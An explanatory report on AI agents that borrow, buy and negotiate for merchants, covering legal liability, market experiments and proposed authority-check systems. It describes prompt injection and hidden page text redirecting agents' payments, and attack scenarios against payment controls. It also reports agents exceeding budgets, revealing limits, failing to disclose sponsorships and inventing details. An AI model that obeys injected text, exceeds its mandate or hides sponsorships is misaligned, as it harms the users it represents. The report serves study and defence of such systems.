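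Section 10 lets a person cancel a transaction if she made a mistake in dealing with another party's electronic agent and that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. This would help an owner who typed $200,000 instead of $20,000 on a page with no confirmation step. It probably wouldn't help if her own agent made the mistake, since the official comments treat a program's error as a system error.

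Another part of section 10 is more promising. If two parties agree on a security procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel a mistaken message the procedure would have caught. The official comments describe a buyer whose own computer changes an order from 100 items to 1,000. Suppose the lender had agreed to text the merchant a code before accepting any fee above $2,000, but forgot. The merchant would have a good argument for cancelling, although the lender might reply that an agent's bad decision is not an "error" in a message.

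If neither rule applies, the general law of mistake does. It seldom releases someone from a contract because of her own mistake unless the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

### The agent that accepted $2,400

In this fictional case, a merchant tells her own agent to find $20,000 and accept a fee of up to $2,000. The agent logs in to the platform with her password and accepts lender A's offer, which has a $2,400 fee.

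The merchant would argue that she never authorised the extra $400. Her case is much stronger if the lender knew about the limit. She could also try to recover the $400 from the company that supplied the agent, unless its terms exclude such losses.

The platform would say that it only passed on an acceptance from a valid login, and that its terms make her responsible for anyone who uses that login. If the platform had run the agent, she could ask whether its $600 commission had influenced the agent's choice.

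The lender would say that an ordinary fee gave it no reason to suspect a mistake. It might also rely on a promise like the one in RoboCent's loan agreement, that whoever signs has authority to bind the business. But if the lender's rules required the owner to apply personally, the merchant could ask why the lender relied on a program. The lender might answer that she broke those rules by letting the program apply for her.

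The likely results below are inferences from general principles, and the parties' contracts or a particular state's law could change them.

| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| She told only the agent about the $2,000 limit | She owes the $2,400 fee |
| The lender received her limit before the agent accepted | She can refuse the loan if she acts promptly |
| Hidden text on the lender's page made the agent accept | She can cancel if she can prove it |
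| She learned of the fee and then spent the money | She owes the fee, because spending the money suggests that she approved the loan |

The parties might be better off settling. If the platform gave up $400 of its commission, the merchant would pay $2,000 and the lender would still keep $1,800.

To support her case, she would need a dated copy of her original instruction, stored where the agent couldn't change it. She would also need the exact page the agent read, including any hidden text, and the platform's record of the login. The agent's explanation would be weak evidence because it might not give the real reason. A signed limit, such as an AP2 mandate, would help most if the lender had received it before the agent accepted.

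But showing lender A her limit before it quotes a price would weaken her bargaining position. She could instead tell every lender in writing that her agent may collect offers but may not accept them. That reveals nothing about what she would pay and makes it hard for any lender to claim it believed the agent could commit her to a loan.

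## Experiments with agents that buy, sell and negotiate for different parties

If a merchant tells lenders that her agent may collect offers but not accept them, she is protected against a loan she never authorised. She still depends on the agent to contact the right lenders, keep her limits private and recommend the cheaper offer, and it can fail at all of these without exceeding its permissions. Researchers have tested how well agents serve the parties they represent by putting buyers' and sellers' agents in the same market.

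### Ordering from simulated restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mainly by researchers at Microsoft. Each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent, both run by language models. The assistant searches for businesses, asks their agents about prices and amenities, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which sold Mexican food in one set of tests and contractors' services in another.

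The researchers measured welfare by adding up the customers' gains. An order that met all of a customer's requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. For example, a customer might want a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The right meal is worth $22 to her, so she gains $13 if she pays $9. If the restaurant has no music, she loses the $9.

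When the market gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Models did worse when they had to write their own searches, but the proprietary models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because they asked about amenities.

Giving the assistants more search results made their purchases worse. When the number of results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

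The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, while third offers rarely won. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but that range doesn't fit every model. GPT-4.1 chose a contractor's first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

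The researchers used three identical businesses to test whether the order of search results mattered. If the offers in the other test were also identical, the customer lost nothing when the agent accepted the first one, and the result shows only that the agents didn't wait. Accepting the first offer does harm when a better one arrives later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit helps explain why longer search results led to worse outcomes, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a bad offer first.

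Some businesses in the market tried to manipulate the assistants with fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

These assistants were instructed to meet the customer's requirements at the lowest price, so none had a reason to act against its customer. The researchers attribute the losses to mistakes.

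### Haggling over houses, cars and phones

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied bargaining between one buyer's agent and one seller's agent. The products and retail prices were real, and GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs. The researchers gave the buyer's agent its user's budget and the seller's agent the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles against each other and themselves, with five budgets for each of 50 products. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

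The researchers measured the effect of unequal agents by comparing average prices with those reached when DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both sides. They used the 39 negotiations that every pair in the comparison had completed.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | About 7% lower |
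| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower |

A weak agent therefore hurt a seller more than a buyer. The figures measure changes in price, so they understate the seller's percentage loss of profit. If a seller pays $80 for an item and its agent accepts $86 instead of $100, the price falls by 14% but the profit falls by 70%, from $20 to $6. The average price in these negotiations was over $1.4 million, so the figures mostly reflect expensive property and are a poor guide to bargaining over a phone.

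The agents sometimes exceeded their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.76% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.25%. Negotiating skill did not guarantee that an agent stayed within budget, since o3, the best negotiator overall, overspent in 2.73% of cases, compared with 0.36% for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. All the breaches happened when the budget was below the retail price. Ordinary code could have prevented them by comparing the price with the budget before the agent paid.

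That check would not help with another failure, in which some agents paid more than retail when their budget was 20% above the retail price. The seller's agent typically asked for the budget early on, and the buyer's agent revealed it despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller's agent then asked for about that much. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way.

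Agents with larger budgets also negotiated smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, because an agent with a budget far below the retail price can't accept a small discount without breaking its limit. The payments above retail are better evidence that a generous limit can cost the buyer money.

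### Project Deal: real goods and unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment from December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend, let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without asking anyone for approval.

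Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People exchanged goods according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus runs, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The same person completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are noticeable differences given the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

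People showed little sign of noticing a difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model they had used, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run.

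That split is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. With only 28 people, a standard statistical test would detect a preference for Opus only if at least 20 chose it. They also ranked different bundles of goods, so someone might reasonably prefer a bundle that cost a few dollars more because it contained a better book.

Telling the agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

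The agents also made odd mistakes. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a story about moving into a new home. The invented story was harmless, but an agent that made up details about a merchant's business in a loan application could expose the merchant to a claim that she had misled the lender.

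### Do the results hold for newer models?

The two 2025 studies used models that are now old, so their exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. But people with weaker agents were also at a disadvantage in Project Deal, where newer models traded people's own belongings.

The preference for first offers is harder to assess. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests what booking agents choose when several options meet the user's needs, requires each model to pass a check for this preference. If a model simply takes the first offer, its choices can't be used to measure how it weighs price against quality. The researchers evidently didn't think it safe to assume that newer models no longer favor first offers, and a lending platform shouldn't assume it either.

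Later studies make Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance to fake awards and reviews look less reassuring. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models a choice between a well-known brand and an invented one with identical specifications. When the invented brand's description claimed scientific support or satisfied users, the models chose it between 50% and 73% of the time. Pressure tactics, such as claims that stocks were running out, worked at most 12.9% of the time. The claims of support may have worked so well because the products did not differ in quality. But *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added false claims to worse options and found that even highly capable models could overlook the best one.

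A page's layout can also influence agents that operate websites as a person would. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models from three companies and found all of them highly susceptible to design tricks that work on people. Reasoning before acting helped mainly the largest models resist preselected options, but it also changed which other tricks worked. Similarly, sponsored placement misled a recent model in *CAVEAT*'s simulated shop.

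Lenders could also tailor the descriptions that agents read when deciding which company's software to use. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) measures how such descriptions affect a model's choice of tool and acknowledges that companies could use the same measurements to attract more agents.

### When the operator gets paid

In these tests, the outside seller tried to influence the buyer's agent. A platform's own assistant may instead favour whichever company pays the platform. In the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, this happened much more often with some models than others. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest of these three rates, but when users asked for a particular airline and it brought up a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

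The models were also more likely to recommend the expensive flight to users who seemed well off. Maier and colleagues examined this in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. A lending assistant that behaved like this could be more likely to recommend the expensive loan to a merchant with healthy sales, even though she might qualify for a better one.

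In Maier and colleagues' tests, instructing GPT-4o to put customers first cut its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. A customer's request for a comparison table cut the rate to zero.

Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents avoided products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). A platform that wanted to promote lender A to merchants' own agents might therefore do better with a "recommended" badge than with an honest "Sponsored" label.

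Evidence from real users is rarer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, involving 2,012 people. Users were much more likely to choose a sponsored e-book when a chatbot actively persuaded them than when it appeared in ordinary search results. But when offered $1 in place of the book, the persuaded users were not significantly less likely to keep it. Persuasion can therefore change what people choose without making them measurably less satisfied, at least with something as cheap as an e-book.

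### How far to trust these experiments

One objection is that the goods were not real. This applies fully to the restaurant market, and largely to the haggling over houses and cars, where nobody bought anything. It applies only partly to Project Deal, because people exchanged goods after a run in which all the agents were Opus. But the comparison between Opus and Haiku depends on the mixed runs, whose deals nobody carried out. Participants didn't know which of the four runs was real when they gave their instructions, so they had reason to take them all seriously.

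The small stakes matter more for the people than for the agents. Someone who overlooks $3 on a bag of ping-pong balls might read a $20,000 loan offer closely. Anthropic also tested its own models on its staff, who had volunteered and were trading with colleagues, and a lender's agent would presumably bargain harder.

Instructions can also change the results, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately did little to refine theirs. Project Deal found no clear benefit from aggressive instructions, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites simulated bargaining in which sellers' agents got higher prices when told to open with a high figure. These findings may be compatible, since "negotiate hard" describes an attitude, while "open high" and "make a comparison table first" give the agent a specific step to carry out. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is better designed to settle the question because it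 varies the model's capability, maker and instructions separately, and compares the resulting supply-chain deals with what game theory predicts for rational negotiators.

The choice of model to score replies can change a result considerably. Maier and colleagues had three language models judge the same 1,000 replies, and they counted 47%, 65% and 71% as recommending the sponsored flight. Asking for a comparison table had a large effect whichever model judged the replies.

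### Choosing between two loan offers

No published experiment appears to have tested a borrower's agent against a lender's agent. The closest are the payday-loan tests, in which the assistant was instructed to promote certain lenders. The ten open models that Maier and colleagues tested promoted them in 958 of 1,000 trials. A simple program counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan". The result shows that these models would usually promote harmful credit when instructed to, but not how they would rank two ordinary business loans.

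Lending also differs from shopping in two ways that none of these markets reproduces. A lender's price depends on what it learns about the merchant, whereas the simulated restaurants had no reason to care who was ordering. The experiments also ended with the sale, so they could not capture the harm from a bad loan, which may not reach the merchant until months later.

The findings still suggest some precautions for the invented $20,000 loan. Suppose lender A offers its $2,400 fee within seconds and lender B takes a day to offer $2,000. An agent that favours early offers might recommend A before B replies. Ordinary code could instead wait for both replies or a fixed deadline, then sort the offers by total cost. Sorting would still be useful under India's rule that platforms must show every matching offer. The merchant would get a complete list, but the restaurant market suggests that an agent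 may choose badly from a long one.

Unequal bargaining skill would matter less if both fees were fixed, as they are in Stripe's programme. If a lender is willing to negotiate, the merchant should avoid giving her agent a maximum fee, because the agent could reveal it. She could instead put the limit in the code that checks the final offer.

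## Proposals for checking an agent's authority before money moves

A borrowing limit written in code protects a merchant only if the agent can't bypass it, and a lender that receives the agent's application can't see whether the code ran. Several recent proposals would have software outside the agent check each request and produce proof that other companies can verify. None reports results from a real lending programme.

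### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Many services that let an outside app read a user's data use a standard called OAuth. The user signs in and approves the request without giving the app her password. The app then receives an access token, which specifies what the app may do and for how long.

An ordinary token may not show that an agent is involved, so a lender could mistake the agent's requests for the merchant's own. An OAuth extension called token exchange helps by letting software swap one token for another that can name both the user (the "subject") and whoever is acting for her (the "actor"). For example, a merchant's orchestrator could exchange its token so that a helper agent can get one quote.

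| | Orchestrator's token | Helper's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The merchant | The merchant |
| Actor | The orchestrator | The helper, acting for the orchestrator |
| Permitted actions | Read sales totals; request quotes from lenders A and B | Request one quote from lender B |
| Expires | Friday at 18:00 | Wednesday at 12:00 |

The helper has fewer permissions than the orchestrator and less time to use them, which engineers call "attenuation". Even if hidden text deceives the helper, the helper can't read the merchant's sales or apply to lender A. The server that issues the helper's token has to compare it with the orchestrator's and refuse anything broader, because the token's format doesn't guarantee these limits.

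*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending OAuth with a token for delegating authority to agents. According to *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, South and colleagues noted that a user might have to sign in separately at each service her agent uses. They also considered verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the holder can show to many companies. These reduce the need for one central provider to vouch for everyone.

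Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it. If the merchant lowers her limit from $20,000 to $10,000 on Tuesday, a token issued on Monday still has the $20,000 limit.

### Why cancelling permission is slow

A merchant can cancel her agent's permission with one click, but every company that might accept that permission has to learn that it was cancelled. Companies often save a copy of the list of cancelled permissions to avoid checking it online for each request, but the copy is out of date as soon as someone cancels another permission.

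Blackburn and colleagues, who work for ChainIT, which sells an authorisation system, give a rule for how old such a copy may be. The maximum age is the shorter of two limits, one for the transaction's risk level and one from the organisation's policy. Suppose Lender B saved the list at 9:50, the merchant cancels her agent's permission at 10:00, and the limits are 60 minutes for risk and 30 minutes for policy. Lender B could still accept the agent's application until 10:20 without breaking the rule.

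The design requires a live check for high-risk transactions, such as a large payment or one to a new recipient. A $20,000 loan would presumably count as high-risk. The check works only if the lender knows which company to ask and that company answers.

Handovers make it harder to cancel an agent's permission. If the orchestrator has already obtained a token for its helper, cancelling the orchestrator's permission should also stop the helper. A single server can enforce this inside one company, but if another company's server issued the helper's token, the two servers need an agreed way to pass on the cancellation.

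### The model proposes and separate code decides

A valid token shows what the agent may do in general, but not that a particular payment is acceptable. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) propose in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* that a language model should never have standing power to pay. It would only be able to submit a proposal, which they call a financial action intent.

The intent is a structured form that states who the agent acts for, the action, the amount, the recipient and the payment route. A separate control service compares it with the organisation's current policy, the agent's mandate, any required approvals and the state of the accounts. All of this runs in deterministic code. If the intent passes, the service issues a signed token for that action alone. The software that sends the money, called the execution adapter, then applies this rule:

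Execute(I, t) = 1 ⇔ Verify(τ) ∧ Bind(τ, h(I)) ∧ t < t_exp ∧ Unused(n)

Here I is the intent, t is the current time and τ is the token. The adapter pays only if the token has a genuine signature, contains the hash of this intent, hasn't passed its expiry time t_exp, and has a single-use number n that nobody has used. If someone changes the payout account after the control service has approved the intent, the hash no longer matches and the adapter refuses to pay.

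The control service also records a reason code for each refusal, such as "approval missing". The model can add an explanation, but this doesn't affect the decision. Gong and colleagues caution that a reason code may not meet a lender's legal duty to explain a decision. A code can show why the software blocked a payout, but not necessarily why the lender refused the merchant credit.

Under the proposal for lending, the control service would check whether the loan product is available to the borrower, whether the lender has approved the version of the model in use, and whether the loan would exceed limits on concentration (lending too much to similar borrowers). A credit committee would remain responsible for the lending policy, and a person would review some refusals.

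### What the prototype blocked

Gong and colleagues built a prototype and ran the same 12 scenarios in each of four areas of finance, including lending. Nine of the 12 were attacks, for a total of 36. The researchers compared three designs: an agent with direct access to payments, an agent whose own software made the checks beforehand, and the full system with a separate control service.

| Attacks that succeeded | Direct access | Checks in the agent's software | Separate control service |
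|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive amount, wrong asset, expired mandate or missing approval | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Outdated policy, prompt injection, changed recipient, changed payment route or repeated request | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

All three designs also accepted the eight legitimate requests. In four other cases, the payment went through but the seller never delivered the service. Only the full system kept these transactions open, because it required evidence of delivery as well as payment.

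These results show that the mechanism works as intended, but they provide little evidence about real attackers. The researchers wrote the attacks and both weaker designs, and they used no live language model. They acknowledge that rates of exactly zero or 100% are expected when a design either always makes a check or lacks it.

The agent's own checks caught an excessive amount but missed a change of recipient made after the checks had finished. A lender should therefore check the payout account at the moment it pays, even if it checked the same account when the merchant applied.

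The prototype handled one request at a time. It also didn't test stolen keys, collusion or an attacker who controls the control service.

### Two agents and one $100,000 limit

A main aim of the design by Blackburn and colleagues is to handle several requests at once. The design starts with a versioned record of who in an organisation may do what, up to what amount and until when. An authorised person can use this record to grant an agent part of her own authority. In their example, a finance director may approve payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver for those above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month with approved suppliers.

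When someone changes an agent's grant of authority, the system adds a new entry and keeps the old one, so an investigator can see what the agent was allowed to do on any past date. Before each payment, the system checks that the grant is still valid and that each piece of supporting evidence, such as a sanctions check, is recent enough for its purpose. A person can approve a payment above the agent's limit, but the approval covers only that payment.

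The system then reserves the money. Suppose a merchant with several shops lets two agents borrow up to $100,000 between them to buy inventory, and each agent finds a $60,000 loan at almost the same moment.

| Time | Without reservation | With reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent 1 sees $100,000 available | Agent 1 reserves $60,000, leaving $40,000 |
| 10:00:01 | Agent 2 sees $100,000 available | Agent 2 requests $60,000 and the system refuses |
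| 10:00:05 | Agent 1 accepts its loan | Agent 1 accepts its loan |
| 10:00:06 | Agent 2 accepts its loan | Agent 2 has no authority to accept |
| Total borrowed | $120,000 | $60,000 |

Without a reservation, the merchant borrows $20,000 too much even though both checks are correct when the agents make them. Reservation prevents this by checking and reducing the balance in a single step, which Zhou and Zhang also propose.

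If agent 1's loan falls through, the system releases the $60,000. If the lender doesn't reply, the system must check whether the loan went through before releasing the money or trying again. Card payments are usually confirmed quickly, but a lender may take days to decide, and agent 2 can't use the $60,000 in the meantime. The merchant should reserve money when an agent is about to accept an offer, not when it requests a quote. Otherwise, an agent requesting two quotes for the same $60,000 loan would have to reserve $120,000.

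After the reservation and any approvals, the system issues a single-use credential. Like the token Gong and colleagues propose, it contains a hash of the exact transaction. The credential lasts seconds or minutes, so if a merchant applies on Monday and gets her money on Thursday, the system would need to run a fresh check and issue the credential on Thursday.

Reservation works only if every lender requires the credential. If lender A requires it but lender B doesn't, agent 2 can still borrow from B after the system has refused it. Blackburn and colleagues concede that existing payment networks don't universally accept their credentials, so each network would need extra software to check them. Their paper describes the company's own product and includes no test results.

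### Delegation as a live map

Ibrahim and Li, at a Huawei research centre, store permissions in a graph that maps the links between people, agents and records. A link might show that the merchant's bookkeeper may read the sales ledger, or that the bookkeeper has delegated to the orchestrator. When an agent asks to read something, the software follows the links that exist at that moment.

An agent can access a record only if an unbroken chain of delegation connects it to a person who may read that record, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the record belongs to. If the bookkeeper leaves and loses access to the ledger, the orchestrator and its helpers lose whatever access depended on the bookkeeper, even if nobody cancels their permissions. By contrast, a token could keep working until it expired.

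The links can also set a time when the delegation ends, restrict it to the company's network, require several people's approval or limit the number of handovers. A limit of zero would stop the orchestrator from using helpers.

Companies can add this layer to the permissions they already have. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under stated conditions, it doesn't change what any person may do, and that every permission it gives an agent traces back to a person who has the same permission and delegated to the agent. They don't prove that the agent is working for that person now, which matters when a platform uses one agent for many merchants. An agent with active sessions for two merchants could pass the check for one merchant's ledger while answering the other, which is the confused deputy problem again. A separate agent identity for each merchant would avoid this.

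The framework also leaves each industry to define what counts as narrower access. Monthly sales totals clearly reveal less than a full ledger, but it is harder to say whether three months of bank statements reveal less than two years of sales totals. The platform and the lender would have to agree on an answer before software could enforce it.

Ibrahim and Li measured the speed of their system on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest Google Drive test, with about 786,000 links, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, up from 5.3 without the agent layer. The average roughly doubled because a few checks took much longer. These checks are fast enough for a loan. The bigger obstacle is the design's reliance on a central system that everyone trusts, since a platform, a lender and a merchant each run their own systems.

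### Proving which company is behind an agent

GLEIF manages the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that identifies an organisation across countries, and a digital version that can also show who holds a role in that organisation. To address the gap in checking an agent's authority between companies, GLEIF proposes in a working paper to add an Agent Mandate Credential, which is separate from AP2's mandates.

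The result is a chain of signed credentials. The first identifies the company, the second shows that a particular person is its finance director, and the third shows that she authorized this agent to take certain actions up to a limit. A lender could verify the whole chain without having dealt with the company before. The agent wouldn't need her bank password, because the credentials prove its authority and the payment company keeps the account details.

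The chain contains facts that change slowly, such as who the finance director is. It can't show how much of a limit the company has used, or whether the recipient was added to a sanctions list this morning. GLEIF leaves those checks to a "policy engine", a separate program that checks each transaction when it happens.

Its paper lists five candidates to run the policy engine, each with commercial reasons to want the job: the company's bank, the payment network, an identity network, a specialised start-up and the company itself. According to the paper, running one's own engine doesn't scale to small and medium-sized businesses, which include most merchants in this kind of lending.

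GLEIF also has an interest in the proposal, which would create a new use for its identifier and names GLEIF as a possible operator of the policy engine. Contributors to the paper include people from Curvy Protocol, zERC20 and Terminal 3, whose products it presents as examples. GLEIF says the paper isn't its official position.

A lender needs a recognised company identity regardless of those interests, since it has to know whom it can ask to repay. But an LEI is only one way to establish that identity. A lender that already has a merchant's tax number and has checked her identity might gain little from an LEI, and a small shop may not have one.

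Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that central registration suits agents poorly because people can copy and retire them quickly. They prefer to give each agent an identifier that it can prove it controls by using a cryptographic key, along with a signed link to a responsible person. This would make it easier to create a new agent for each task, but the lender would still need to establish who the responsible person is and whether she is authorized to borrow for the business.

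GLEIF's plan is at an early stage. GLEIF hasn't defined the credential's exact format, payment companies have no standard way to check it, and it is undecided whether an agent may pass its credential's authority to another agent. The paper describes pilot projects but reports no results from them.

### One loan application through all the checks

Suppose a merchant wants $20,000 from lender B, which arranges loans for a partner bank. An independent company runs a control service that stores her limits and checks what her agent proposes. This combination is illustrative, and nobody has published a test of it.

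| Step | Who runs the check | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Record what the agent may do | Control service | Proof that the owner may borrow for the business |
| Release 12 months of sales totals | Platform | Confirmation from the control service that the agent may send them to lender B |
| Accept the application | Lender B | The merchant's company credential, the agent's current permission and the platform's sales figures |
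| Approve the credit | Partner bank | Lender B's risk assessment and the records behind it |
| Compare the offer with her limits and reserve $20,000 | Control service | Lender B's signed offer, including the fee and the name of the bank |
| Confirm the offer | The owner, on a screen the agent can't control | The exact offer from the control service |
| Pay out | Partner bank | A single-use credential from the control service, and proof that the payout account is hers |
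| Record the debt | Partner bank and control service, separately | The payment record from the merchant's own bank |

Since only the partner bank can decide to lend, it should treat the merchant's credential as one condition for paying, alongside its own credit approval.

The bank can use the hash in the credential to detect whether the payout account changed after the owner confirmed the offer, but only if that offer included the account number.

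Suppose the platform's sales figures are wrong because it counted refunds as sales. The platform signs the figures, lender B verifies the signature, and every check passes, so the bank approves a loan the merchant can't afford. Gong and colleagues separate rules that code can enforce, such as a $20,000 limit, from claims that code can trace to a source but can't confirm are true. The sales figures are the second kind, so the lender still needs another source, such as bank statements.

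### Who keeps the record, and whose policy wins

A large company could maintain its own record of who may borrow. A shop owner would probably use whatever her platform provides, which lets the platform influence the limits. For example, the default setting might let the platform's agent contact only the lender that pays the higher commission. An independent service has less reason to do this, but it costs money and may fail. The merchant should keep her own signed copy of the record, so that she doesn't depend on one company as Synapse's customers did.

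Anyone who can edit the record can defeat the checks without deceiving the agent. An attacker who raises the merchant's limit to $200,000 can then submit a request that every program accepts. Gong and colleagues suggest requiring more approvers and a waiting period before a large increase takes effect. A one-person shop has no second approver, but it could still use the waiting period and warn the owner through a separate channel.

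Policies can also conflict. The merchant's policy may allow only monthly sales totals to leave the platform, while lender B requires access to her bank account. Blackburn and colleagues say that an agent may do only what all the limits that apply to it allow. Here the agent can't satisfy both policies, so it has to stop and ask the merchant, who can then share more data or try another lender.

The overlap rule works less well for duties. Suppose the merchant's policy requires every recipient to delete her records after 30 days, but the law requires the lender to keep evidence of its decision for longer. If the lender followed the stricter limit, it would break the law. The parties need to settle such conflicts in a contract before the agent sends anything. They should also agree whose record to rely on for each fact. For example, they could use the merchant's record to establish whether the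 agent had permission and the lender's to establish whether the loan was approved.

### Delay and cost

GLEIF estimates that checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the verifier already has the latest keys and cancellation data. Fetching everything afresh could take several seconds. These figures come from the paper and a workshop, and GLEIF says someone should measure the real ones.

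Repeated checks could cost a large share of a tiny payment between agents, such as those GLEIF cites on one network, which averaged about $0.39. They would add little to the cost or time of a $20,000 loan that takes days to arrange, so a lender has little excuse for relying on a saved list of cancelled permissions.

Lenders would probably spend more on connecting the systems than on running the checks. Each lender would need to support the credential, agree on what its limits mean and handle refusals. A lender that receives few applications from agents may find it cheaper to send the owner a confirmation link, which the merchant loans described earlier use in some form.

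Live checks also mean that a loan can fail because the control service is offline. Gong and colleagues propose blocking the payment in that case unless the organisation has prepared a manual procedure with its own approvals and records. A merchant who needs stock by Friday may press the lender to skip the check, so the organisation should set out in the procedure, in advance, who can approve the loan and how that person confirms the owner's identity.

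### A harmful loan that passes every check

Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop an authorised person from being deceived, or several authorised people from colluding. A person can also honestly approve a bad deal, as with the overpriced mugs in the AP2 example. If the merchant allows fees of up to $2,500 and her agent shows her only lender A's offer, she can confirm it and every check will pass.

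The control service could wait for both lenders' replies and compare their total fees, as suggested earlier for the agent's own code. This check would cover only the lenders on her list, and it assumes that the total fee is the right measure. Lender A's loan might be better for her if its repayments shrink when sales are slow.

A rule about fees also can't determine whether the merchant should borrow at all. If her shop has a 20% chance of default, even the cheaper loan may leave her worse off than no loan. A lender could require a person to review applications above a chosen level of risk, but this could miss her application, because lender A estimated her risk at 8% from an agent's summary that left out the bad months. The reviewer would need the original sales records and a reason to care about more than repayment.
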